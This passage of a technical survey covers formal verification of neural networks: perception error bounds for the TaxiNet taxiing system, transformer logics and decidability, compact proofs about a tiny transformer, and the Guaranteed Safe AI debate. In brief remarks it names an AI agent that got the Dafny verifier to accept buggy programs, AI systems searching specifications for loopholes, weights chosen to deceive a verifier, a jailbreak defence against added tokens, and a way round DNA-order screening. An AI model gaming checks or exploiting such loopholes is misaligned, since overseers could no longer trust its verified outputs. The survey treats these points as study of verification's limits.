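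Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time check. They used a separate set of images to find patterns of neuron values that had always accompanied a large error. When one of these patterns appears, the system discards the picture and takes another. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed the check, and TaxiNet was more accurate on those. The same calculation gives about 0.4 percent instead of 1 percent when it uses the error rates for the images that passed.

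The final theorem is about a random process with fixed probabilities. To apply it to real images, Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are independent samples from the distribution of images the camera will see, and that this distribution doesn't change over time. For simplicity, they also treat errors in distance and heading as independent of each other.

The formal model draws the error at each step independently. But consecutive pictures from a real camera show nearly the same shadow or tyre mark, so whatever caused the first misreading may well cause the second. In the extreme case, a second wrong turn always follows the first, and the probability of failure from right turns is 27 percent instead of 1 percent, even though the measured error rates are the same.

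Sampling error is a smaller problem, because more images reduce it. Another tool calculated confidence intervals for the system's probability of failure, but it couldn't get beyond a horizon of four steps within two hours. It also left out any type of error that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never misread "pointing left" as "pointing right" in 2,101 images, but by the usual calculation the true rate could still be up to about 0.14 percent at 95 percent confidence.

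### The same aircraft in the dark

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of the bright images and 53.87 percent of the dark ones. For a centred aircraft pointing straight ahead, it was correct 964 times in bright light and wrongly reported "pointing left" 44 times. In the dark, it was correct 499 times and wrongly reported "pointing left" 621 times. This error makes the controller turn right.

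They then computed the highest probability of straying too far from the centreline in 40 steps, for an aircraft that starts centred and straight at least 90 percent of the time:

| Lighting | Highest probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Error rates from all images pooled | 30.7% |

An operator who measured TaxiNet by day would correctly calculate a daytime risk of at most 3 percent. At night the premises of that calculation are false, and the upper bound on the risk rises to 55 percent with the same network, controller and aircraft. Pooling day and night images doesn't solve the problem, because the pooled figure describes an aircraft for which the light changes at random at every step. It overstates the risk by day and understates it by night.

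Since nobody knows in advance how the light will change, Watson and colleagues provide a rule that covers any order of conditions. It uses a statement φ about where the aircraft is likely to be, which works like the invariant of a loop. Suppose that whenever φ holds at the start of a stretch, the probability of an error during the stretch is at most ε, and φ holds again at the end if there was no error. Then the probability of an error in k stretches is at most

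1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

With ε = 0.01 and ten stretches, this gives 9.6 percent. The rule works for any mixture of the conditions that somebody has listed and photographed. Fog and snow would each need their own images and error rates, and without them the theorem doesn't apply to an aircraft in those conditions.

### Contracts for perception

A perception contract limits the error without describing the pictures. For each true state x, it gives a set M(x) of estimates that the perception system may return, for example all distances within 1 metre of the true one. Li and colleagues require two things of it:

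- Conformance: for every state x and every environment e in a given range, the system's estimate is in M(x).
- Correctness: if the estimates may be anything in M(x), the aircraft still meets its requirement.

Together these conditions imply that the aircraft meets its requirement in those environments. The second condition contains no images, so ordinary verification tools can prove it. Researchers can also work backwards from the requirement to the weakest conditions that perception must meet, without looking at the network.

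All the difficulty is now in conformance, and nobody proves that. Li and colleagues estimate it from samples. If a fraction p̂ of n random samples satisfies the contract, then with confidence 1 − δ the true fraction is at least

p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 samples, 99 percent of them conforming, and δ = 0.01, the true fraction is at least 97.5 percent. At ten pictures per second, the system could still break its contract every four seconds on average. The safety theorem requires conformance every time, and 1 percent of the samples already fail that requirement. The 97.5 percent bound also holds only if pictures from future flights follow the same distribution as the samples.

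Contracts are still useful for finding the conditions under which a system is safe. Li and colleagues applied them to an automated landing system that guides an aircraft down from 2,300 metres away. Their algorithm narrows the range of lighting and starting positions until the proof succeeds or it finds a counterexample. It can discover dangerous conditions such as a sun low on the horizon.

More recent work uses contracts while the system runs. The system then has only an estimate, so the contract must work in reverse and give a set of true states that could have produced it. If a car's distance estimates can be wrong by 3 metres, a reading of 20 metres means that the car ahead is between 17 and 23 metres away, and a cautious controller uses 17. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) learned such sets from data and used them to land a quadcopter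 safely where the uncorrected controller failed.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tests the idea on simulated cars that follow another vehicle, in conditions including rain and fog. The original system broke its safety requirement in 45 scenarios. Choosing the riskiest of the possible states prevented this in 33 of them and made the journeys only 2.8 percent longer on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 failed because the learned sets didn't always contain the true state. A neural network produced those sets, so the correction depends on a second learned component whose reliability they could test but not prove.

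Watson and colleagues object that a contract doesn't measure safety when perception violates it. Their own probabilities do, but only for conditions that somebody has measured, as the dark images show.

### Specifying the whole system instead

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) accept that a formal specification of a perception component may be impossible, but argue that it may also be unnecessary, and that people should specify what the whole system does instead. For example, they can require a self-driving car to keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves, without mentioning machine learning. For testing the component, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry would accept a "likely specification" inferred from its behaviour. They also want designers to find assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for the proof and that the car can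 monitor as it drives.

This is good advice about where to put the requirement. Boeing's 8-metre limit is precise, and people care about it for its own sake, unlike robustness. The generator, the error rates and the contracts are all used to prove something about the whole system.

But each of those proofs also needed a statement about perception. The requirement on the aircraft doesn't mention images, but the aircraft's path depends on TaxiNet's output for them, so the definition missing from the specification is needed in the environment assumptions instead. Seshia and colleagues themselves write that, for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. They add that a formal model allowing every possible behaviour would produce too many false alarms to be useful. The proof therefore still needs some specification of the component, which doesn't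 have to be exact but must limit the component's errors.

Monitoring has a similar weakness, because the car has to measure its distance from other objects with its own sensors. If the perception network fails to detect a pedestrian and the monitor relies on the same network, the monitor will not detect the error. A separate sensor such as radar would help, but someone would then have to specify what the radar can miss.

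For some systems, the whole system is also no easier to specify than its perception component. A program that looks for tumours in scans should find the tumours, which is the perception task itself. Seshia and colleagues claim only that specifying the whole system is easier "in many if not most cases".

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) proves a limit on what any run-time check can achieve for AI systems that must decide whether their evidence justifies an action. A check is sound if it accepts an observation only when the action is acceptable in every possible world that fits the observation. A sound check can accept every acceptable case only if no two worlds that call for opposite decisions produce the same observation. If fog makes the view from 2 metres off the centreline identical to the view from 9 metres, a sound check based on the camera has to stop the aircraft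 in both places. The proof is relative to a given list of possible worlds, which the people who build the application must supply and which the framework doesn't verify.

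## Proofs about a small transformer and their cost

The possible inputs of a language model are much easier to define than the possible photographs of a taxiway. Each input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and any sequence up to the model's maximum length is allowed. The network itself is the part of a language model that is difficult to translate into logic.

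### How a transformer processes a text

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position, and passes these lists through a series of layers. A typical layer has an attention part, which carries information between positions, and a small network, much like those of ACAS Xu, that processes each position separately. At the end, the model scores every token in the vocabulary and outputs the one with the highest score. To write more than one token, the model adds that token to the input and runs again.

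Attention uses three matrices of weights. They turn the list of numbers at each position into a query q, a key k and a value v. When the transformer updates a position, it multiplies that position's query by the key of each position i to get a score aᵢ. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ))

The result is the average of the values with these weights, p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ.

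Bollig builds a single attention unit, called a head, that finds the largest number in a list. Every query is 1, and each number serves as its own key and value. For the list 3, 7, 4, the scores are 3, 7 and 4. Theorists often replace softmax with hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score. The head then returns exactly 7. With softmax, the weights are 0.017, 0.936 and 0.047, and the head returns 6.79. If the keys were ten times as large, with the values unchanged, the result would be within a trillionth of 7.

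### A formula for every transformer

First-order logic can describe a string by making statements about its positions, such as "there is a position with the letter b". Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, add a majority quantifier M, which means "for at least half of the positions". Their example describes strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's:

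M i. a(i) ∧ M j. b(j) ∧ ¬∃ k, l. (a(k) ∧ b(l) ∧ l < k)

The formula requires at least half of the letters to be a's and at least half to be b's, so there must be equally many of each. Its last part rules out any b before an a. The string aaaabbbb satisfies the formula, aaabbbbb has too few a's, and baaaabbb has a b before the a's.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that for every log-precision transformer that answers yes or no about a string, a single sentence in this logic gives the same answer for strings of every length. Log precision means that the number of bits in the transformer's calculations grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the string's length.

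An earlier translation by other researchers assumed a fixed number of bits, which is closer to real hardware but makes transformers artificially weak on very long strings. A head that spreads its attention evenly over n positions gives each one a weight of 1/n, which rounds to 0 when n is large enough. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, this happens beyond about 2,000 tokens in an 8-bit format and about 100 million in the usual 16-bit format.

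The theorem covers one pass through the network, and its proof fails if the model's output goes back into its input, as it does whenever a chatbot writes an answer. The theorem also translates only from transformers to logic, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences in the logic match no transformer. A preprint, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), claims an exact match with a different logic, in which each attention layer becomes one level of nested "attention quantifiers". Such a formula would closely follow the network's structure, so it might be no easier to read than the network itself.

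Knowing that a formula exists may reveal very little about how a transformer works. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem implies that a transformer's whole computation on an input can be written as a single division. For some whole numbers a, b and i, the transformer's answer is the i-th binary digit of a / b, rounded down. But a and b depend on both the network and the input, so finding them takes all the work, and the division explains nothing. The sentence in logic could be just as unhelpful, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is short or readable. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that people might interpret a model through such sentences, since each part of a sentence is a condition on the input, but they leave this to future work.

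*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that some transformers are exponentially smaller than any equivalent formula in linear temporal logic, a standard language for specifications about sequences of events. The proof covers transformers with unique-hard attention, in which each head selects exactly one position. Whether the same is true for softmax attention at fixed precision is still an open question.

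### What an algorithm can decide about a transformer

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to networks with inputs of fixed length and numbers of fixed size, but theorists usually study transformers without those limits. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether an algorithm can decide if a given transformer accepts any input. Many verification problems contain this question. For example, proving that a transformer accepts only files in which a value follows every key requires showing that it accepts no file with a key that lacks a value.

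| Kind of transformer | Can an algorithm always decide? | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers, inputs of any length | No | n/a |
| Log precision, inputs of any length | No | n/a |
| Inputs up to a given length | Yes | NP-complete in the length, NEXPTIME-complete in the number of digits needed to write it |
| Numbers of fixed size, position codes that repeat | Yes | At most NEXPTIME |
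| Numbers of fixed size, any position codes | Yes | At least NEXPTIME |

The two negative results hold for transformers that use hard attention, pass their attention scores through a small ReLU network, and have position codes that include the position i and the sum 1 + 2 + … + i. Such a transformer can check whether its input describes a solution to a tiling puzzle of unlimited size, and no algorithm can decide for every such puzzle whether a solution exists. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* cites a 2026 result that extends undecidability to softmax when the precision is finite but has no upper limit.

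Translating a log-precision transformer into Merrill and Sabharwal's logic doesn't avoid this. The logic can express addition and multiplication of positions, so a sentence can state that a given equation has a whole-number solution no larger than the length of the string. No algorithm can decide, for every equation, whether it has a whole-number solution of any size.

A deployed language model has numbers of fixed size and a maximum input length, so the only obstacle to answering questions about a single pass is the amount of computation required. NEXPTIME is the class of problems for which checking a proposed solution can take exponential time. A NEXPTIME-hard problem provably has no fast method that always works, whereas for ReLU networks no such method is known. Trying every input is also hopeless, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens.

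Softmax and other smooth functions raise a further question, because they use exponentials. The sigmoid function, for instance, turns z into the number y for which

y × (1 + exp(z)) = exp(z)

Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. Whether this is still possible when statements can also use the exponential function is an open problem, also posed by Tarski. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that such an algorithm exists if and only if there is a general algorithm for verifying neural networks with sigmoid and a few similar activation functions.

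One direction of the equivalence follows from the formula for sigmoid. For the other, Bollig shows how to combine the activation functions to obtain logarithms, invert those to obtain exponentials, and multiply positive numbers using r × s = exp(ln r + ln s). The equivalence is for exact answers to statements of any logical complexity. If a small error is acceptable, computing the range of a network's output is only NP-complete.

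### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

The theorems above apply to whole classes of transformers, including the worst cases. A particular trained transformer may be easier to reason about if somebody understands how it works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a task with an exact specification. Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's weights which algorithm the network carries out.

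The transformer takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It has one layer with one attention head, no feed-forward part, and 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points. Each proof establishes a lower bound on one copy's accuracy over all possible inputs, whereas local robustness covers only the inputs near a given one.

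The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, which takes about 141 trillion arithmetic operations. It gives the exact accuracy, 99.92 percent on average. With ten numbers per input instead of four, there would be more than 10¹⁸ inputs, so this method soon becomes impractical as inputs get longer.

Each of the shorter proofs consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the weights and a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any weights. The argument is short and doesn't depend on the network, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations the program needs.

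#### What the matrices do

With only one layer, the weights can be multiplied out into three main tables, each with 64 rows and 64 columns:

- The attention matrix gives the score of every number when the last number in the list is the query.
- The output matrix gives the effect of attending to a number on each of the 64 possible answers.
- The direct path gives the effect of the last number on the answers without any attention.

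Position also has an effect, but it is so small that removing it from the attention scores left the accuracy unchanged.

In the attention matrix, the score hardly depends on the query and rises by about 1.24 from each number to the next. Since softmax uses exponentials, each number gets about exp(1.24) ≈ 3.5 times as much attention as the number just below it. In the output matrix, attending to a number raises its score by about 21.7 more than the scores of the other numbers. The network therefore attends to the largest number and copies it.

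For the list 12, 9, 11, 10, these averages give 71 percent of the attention to 12, 21 percent to 11, 6 percent to 10 and 2 percent to 9. The answer 12 leads the answer 11 by about

21.7 × (0.71 − 0.21) ≈ 11

The entries of the direct path have an average size of only about 2.5, so they are unlikely to change the result. The list 12, 11, 11, 11 is harder because the three 11s together get 47 percent of the attention. This shrinks the lead to about 1.5, so the direct path could change the result.

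This explanation predicts that the network is usually right. To turn it into a proof, one has to account for everything it leaves out.

#### From 16.8 million lists to combinations of three numbers

The largest reduction in computation is possible because attention adds up contributions from each position. The right answer's lead over a wrong one, multiplied by a positive total, is a sum with one term for each position. If we ignore the small effect of position, each term depends only on the maximum, the last number, and the number at that position.

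In the list 12, 9, 11, 10, suppose 9 contributes s to the sum and 11 contributes t. Then s + t is at least the smaller of 2s and 2t. If the network is correct on 12, 9, 9, 10 and on 12, 11, 11, 10, it must also be correct on 12, 9, 11, 10. So it is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number, and one other. There are fewer than 64³ = 262,144 such combinations, each with a few possibilities for the number of copies.

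The program also assumes the worst-case order of the numbers, so it doesn't have to try every order. This proof takes about 34 million operations, roughly a four-millionth as many as the exhaustive proof, and establishes an accuracy of 95.3 percent. For longer lists, the number of operations grows only with the square of the length.

#### Avoiding combinations of three

The program can reduce computation further only by using the rest of the explanation to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. A number ten below the maximum gets only about four millionths of the attention that the maximum gets, so the program can treat all sufficiently small numbers alike and assume that each has the worst effect any of them could have.

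It also bounds the parts of the network separately. For example, it finds the most harmful effect that any last number could have through the direct path, then assumes that effect for every list. The resulting bound can be too loose, because the separate worst cases may not be able to occur together. Suppose a quantity f is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, while g is within 1 of 10 when y = 0 and within 1 of 0 when y = 1. Their sum is never below 9, but adding their separate minimums, 0 and −1, gives a bound of only −1. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the average of g for each y into f. The new f is always 10 and what remains of g is at least −1, so the bound is 9.

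| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| No combinations of three | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without moving the averages | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Attention matrix simplified | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Attention matrix and direct path simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Both simplified, with the cheapest bounds on what is left over | 2 million | 28.3% |

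The simplified versions replace a table of 4,096 entries with one or two dominant patterns and a bound on the remainder. This approximates the attention matrix very well, because its main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. The last three proofs still save no computation overall. In larger networks, the simplifications would reduce the computation needed for the attention matrix and the direct path, but the program still has to multiply out the whole output matrix, so the total computation grows as fast as before.

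These bounds are all correct, but they are weak guarantees. A network with a proved accuracy of 95.3 percent could be wrong on 787,000 inputs. That may be acceptable for finding the largest number, but not for a property that must never fail.

### Why small remainders add up

The attention matrix is the product of four smaller matrices. Gross and colleagues could simplify the product, but simplifying each factor before multiplying made the proof useless. The remainder in each factor was small, but a valid bound had to cover the worst possible combination of remainders, which made it orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

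As a simplified example, suppose every entry in each factor's remainder is either 1 or −1. The network's internal lists have 32 numbers, so each entry in the product of four such matrices is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and the sum typically has a size of about √32,768 ≈ 181. If all the signs agree, it is 32,768. A proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 32,768, which is about 181 times the typical size. Each further matrix multiplies this ratio by almost six, and a language model has dozens of layers.

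Multiplying the matrices out would reveal the true error, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason, understandable to humans, why such errors cancel. They also found no way to bound the output matrix with little computation. They knew that it copied numbers, but not how the weights produced the copying.

Their results support the idea that understanding shortens proofs. The closer a network's attention matrix was to a single pattern, the higher the accuracy they could prove with the same method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of explanations, because an inaccurate explanation gives a poor bound and a complicated one gives a long proof. But the explanation of this network came from ordinary interpretability methods, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs led to no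 qualitatively new insight.

### Later proofs and extracted programs

Researchers have since found useful bounds for small networks that do modular addition (clock arithmetic) and related operations, and more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to proving bounds for larger models is that people must devise each proof by hand. The paper explores automating more of this work with crosscoders, which are trained to break a network's internal numbers into simpler features. It lists building a formal proof from one of the circuits it examines as future work.

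*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves narrower claims. It starts with an observation about one input, such as which tokens get the most attention, and proves that the observation holds for all inputs within a small distance of that one. This is local robustness applied to the inside of the network, and it makes the observation more reliable only near the original input.

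A readable program that did the same as the network would be more useful, because people could apply the ordinary methods for programs. Translation already works in the opposite direction. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues built a compiler that turns programs in RASP, a small language for computations that transformers can do, into transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal propose their own logic, or a friendlier version of it, as a target language for programs extracted from networks, because it can express every log-precision transformer and RASP may not. So far this is only a proposal. Michaud and colleagues have extracted programs automatically, but from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and the networks had an internal state of just two numbers.

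*BlockCert* (2025) replaces each block of a transformer with an extracted version and attaches a certificate of how closely the two agree. It then combines these certificates into one for the whole model. The combined certificate summarises how the reassembled model performed when rerun on particular inputs, so it doesn't provide a guarantee for every input.

### Heuristic arguments instead of proofs

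Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead of the worst case. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded their study. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu propose heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them.

Prime numbers are a good example. Near one million, about 7.2 percent of whole numbers are prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about 0.52 percent of the time. But a large prime n is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimate to 1.05 percent. Taking divisibility by 3 into account lowers it to 0.79 percent. Further corrections get smaller, and the estimate settles near 0.69 percent, which agrees well with actual counts, although nobody has proved that there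 are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2.

For the matrices of random signs, a heuristic argument would give 181 instead of 32,768. If someone found that the signs in two of the matrices tended to agree, the estimate would rise. Heuristic arguments would avoid the explosion of worst cases that ruined the compact proofs, and they could still depend on the network's structure and not just on samples of its behaviour.

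A heuristic estimate may be wrong even if every step follows the rules, so a verifier that accepted such arguments would not be sound. Training adjusts all the matrices together, so there is no general reason to expect their remainders to be independent. Someone trying to deceive the verifier could choose weights whose errors reinforce each other, much as Szász and colleagues built classifiers whose answers depended on rounding. A heuristic estimate is therefore more convincing for a network that nobody has tampered with.

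### How far this is from a language model

A transformer with 8,320 weights is tens of millions of times smaller than one with hundreds of billions. It has one layer, takes only four tokens as input, and lacks the feed-forward parts and normalisation steps of a real language model. Its specification is one line long, but nobody has written a specification for answering questions well.

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) describes the guarantees that people offer for large language models, none of which covers the worst case of the network's own computation. Some are statistical and hold for prompts drawn from a particular distribution, and others come from monitors that check a system's actions as it runs. One method, Erase-and-Check, protects against attackers who add a limited number of tokens to a harmful prompt. It deletes tokens in many combinations and runs a safety filter on each shortened prompt.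 One of these is the original harmful prompt, so the filter is at least as likely to catch the altered version as the original. This guarantee is about the filter and the deletions, so it would hold for any language model.

Perhaps learned computation often has no description that is both short and faithful. The toy network is the strongest evidence for this. People know exactly what it should do and can explain in two sentences how it does it, and its attention matrix is almost a single pattern. Yet the proofs that take the least computation guarantee less than half of its accuracy. A language model also stores many unrelated facts, and any faithful description of how it answers questions about them would have to include those facts.

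But the description used in a proof only has to be right about what the specification covers, not about every weight. The proof with combinations of three numbers came within five percentage points of the true accuracy using a tiny fraction of the computation. Gross and colleagues lacked a way to justify ignoring the remainder that took little computation, which is a smaller problem than having no description at all. The theorem about exponentially long formulas also leaves the question open, because it shows only that such transformers exist, not that training produces them. It may also be possible to train networks whose remainders are easier to bound, just as people already train image classifiers to make robustness proofs easier.

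## Proposals to prove whole AI systems safe

Useful proofs about the inside of a language model are out of reach, since even the shortest proofs about a transformer with 8,320 weights guaranteed very little. One response is to leave the network out of the proof and reason about how its decisions affect the world. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). His coauthors include Sanjit Seshia, who had argued for specifying whole systems, and Steve Omohundro, who later defended the approach against critics.

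### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. It turns the environment assumptions into an explicit formal model.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI system meets the specification if the world behaves as the world model predicts.

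The guarantee is quantitative, so it may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm never happens.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models run from level 0, which means having no explicit model, to level 5. The levels in between include trained simulators that people can't inspect and models that experts have audited. Specifications run from 0 to 7, and the top level would state everything people want in every situation. Verifiers run from 0 to 10, and strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. On these scales, much of today's safety testing would count as a weak version of the same method, with an unwritten world model and a verifier that only samples behaviour.

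### A proof that never mentions the network

The AI system's output may be a plan, a design or a control signal, and the verifier can check that output without knowing how the network produced it. Suppose an AI system controls the pump of a water tank, and the water level must be between 1 and 9 metres at the end of every hour. The world model is

new level = h + u − d

where h is the present level, u is what the pump adds in the next hour, and d is what customers use, all in metres. The world model also assumes that d is between 0 and 2. The worst cases are d = 0 and d = 2, so the new level is acceptable for every possible demand exactly when

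3 ≤ h + u ≤ 9

At a level of 5 metres, the network may therefore output any value up to 4 metres. A small program can check each output with two comparisons. If the check fails, a backup rule takes over and adds 2 metres when the level is below 3 and nothing otherwise. The backup rule also satisfies the condition from any level between 1 and 9. So if the level starts in the permitted range, it is in that range at the end of every later hour, whatever the network outputs.

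This is the same kind of argument as the invariant for Hoare's division program. It stays valid if engineers replace the network with one a thousand times larger.

The proof assumes that the sensor reports the true level, that the pump adds the amount of water the program specifies, that customers never use more than 2 metres in an hour, and that the network has no other way to affect the tank. If a burst main drains 5 metres in an hour while the pump is off, a tank that started at 5 metres will be empty, even though the proof contains no mistake.

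Dalrymple and colleagues allow two further ways to avoid reasoning about a large network. The AI system can write ordinary code for the task, which people then verify and run, or a simpler controller with a proof can serve as a backup, as in the tank example.

The tank is easy because a single number describes both the action and its effect. If the output is a chatbot's answer, the world model has to describe what readers will do with it. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, pointed out in 2024 that even a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. A specification that forbids misinformation therefore has to rule out more than false statements.

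### What screening DNA would require

Both sides of the debate use the example of companies that make DNA to order, since someone could order the genome of a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that the risk of harmful uses of a sequence stays below a conservative limit. Defenders of the approach often describe a narrower goal, a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens.

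DNA is easy to represent as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. If L is a list of forbidden sequences, a narrow specification could be

for every order s, if s contains 50 consecutive letters that also occur in L, the machine refuses s

Ordinary program verification can prove this, but the guarantee has gaps. A customer could order pieces of 49 letters and join them, and the theorem would still hold for every order. DNA encodes proteins in three-letter groups, and most of a protein's building blocks can be spelled in several ways. If each had three spellings, a protein of 100 building blocks would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible DNA sequences. To handle the alternative spellings, the program could translate each order into its protein before comparing. It would still miss viruses that are not on the list and proteins that work just as well with a few building blocks changed.

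Closing those gaps means putting biology and human behaviour into logic:

| What the proof must describe | Refuse listed sequences | Keep the risk of harm below a limit |
|---|---|---|
| The order | A string of letters | The string, and what else the customer has or can buy |
| The machine | A program that compares strings | Also the chemistry that produces the molecule |
| The molecule's effects | Nothing | Its effects on cells, bodies and populations |
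| The people involved | Nothing | What the customer does with it, and who is exposed |
| Harm | A match with the list | A definition that separates a vaccine from a weapon |
| Probability | Nothing | The likelihood of each of these, and a limit on the total |

A conservative world model can treat every unfamiliar sequence as dangerous. This is a sound over-approximation that requires little knowledge of biology, but the machine would then refuse most orders for new research. The less people know about a sequence's effects, the more harmless orders the machine must refuse.

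### The objections of Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds

Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has proved that any machine in the physical world will behave well. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this gave guarantees only about the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50 percent to 40 percent.

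Dickson also doubted that anyone could build the world models. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell models simulated 20 minutes of activity in a deliberately minimal cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to show its effects. A simulation would also need starting data, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. He expected AI to help prove theorems long before it helped model the world. That has held up so far, as AI agents now write proofs about production cryptography, where they can work from a precise published standard.

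Dickson's last objection is that although anyone can check a proof about a synthesiser, they can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them has the circuits the proof describes. Users of a chatbot on someone else's server can't inspect the hardware at all. He concluded that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspections.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used Python testing library Hypothesis, argued that networks with even a few billion weights are far too large for verification tools. He also argued that proofs about real numbers don't apply to the rounded numbers computers use. Both points are right about proofs of a network's internal computation, but they don't affect proofs about only its output.

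His objection to world models is more serious. He said that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that it matches reality accurately enough. A short calculation supports him. Let ε be the proved limit on the probability of harm if the world model is right, and q the probability that it is wrong in a way that matters. Then

probability of harm ≤ ε + q

If q is 1 percent, improving the proof from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers the total only from 1.1 percent to just over 1 percent. The proof gives no information about q, which has to be estimated from experiments and expert judgement.

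Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why. But threat modelling also relies on beliefs about how the world works, and writing those beliefs down as mathematics lets other people find mistakes in them. An explicit world model is therefore useful even when q is too large to call the result a guarantee.

He supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Hand-written or generated code won't match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so people will keep using neural networks for them. Even if a system only gives advice, somebody can turn it into an agent with a simple loop that asks it for the best next action and passes the answer to a robot.

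### The replies

Omohundro agreed with many of Dickson's points but drew a different conclusion. Rice's theorem rules out a method that verifies every program, but he argued that engineers can design systems that are easy to prove things about. He also argued that attackers make proofs more necessary. Tests can bound the failure rate when future inputs resemble the test inputs, but an attacker looks for inputs that don't.

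He rejected the idea that a proof about a physical system needs a full simulation. His example was a weight on a spring. If m is the mass, x the displacement, a the acceleration and k the stiffness of the spring, then m × a = −k × x. With v for the speed, the energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

and its rate of change is v × (ma + kx), which is always zero. The spring can therefore never move farther than √(2E/k) from its resting point. For an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the limit is 10 centimetres, and it holds for a second or a century. Friction only removes energy, so the limit holds with friction as well. It fails if someone pushes the weight.

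This answers the demand for atom-by-atom simulation, since a limit on harm may need much less detail than a prediction. But the spring's limit follows from one conserved quantity, and nobody has found anything similar for the effects of a virus on a population or the behaviour of a large neural network. Omohundro accepted that intelligent systems will be hard to predict in detail, but argued that people can still constrain their behaviour.

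He also pointed out that physicists know the laws that govern everyday life very precisely. Critics answered that engineers use separate approximations for fluids, materials and circuits instead of deriving their formulas from those laws, and use measurements to find out where each approximation works. Even if the critics were wrong about the physics, a usable world model of biology would have to be an approximation, and people would still have to test how well it fits.

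Omohundro considers a proof's social value as important as its strength. An untrusted AI system could submit a bridge design with a proof that the design follows the engineering rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI system or an expert. One critic replied that the rules produce safe bridges because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still succeed. A specification that works for cooperative engineers may therefore fail against a system that searches for its loopholes. Lahiri's agent showed this weakness on a small scale when it got Dafny to accept almost every buggy program.

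Another critic considered a program that interacts with other people's computers. The critic thought it hard but possible to prove that the program can't be hacked, but said that proving it never triggers an unknown bug in some database server requires a formal model of that server and of every other system the program might contact. In reply to a related question, Omohundro narrowed the goal to protecting infrastructure such as software, cryptography and hardware against a specified class of attackers. He doesn't claim to prove that a brain-like system will always act safely.

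### Does every safe system have a safety proof?

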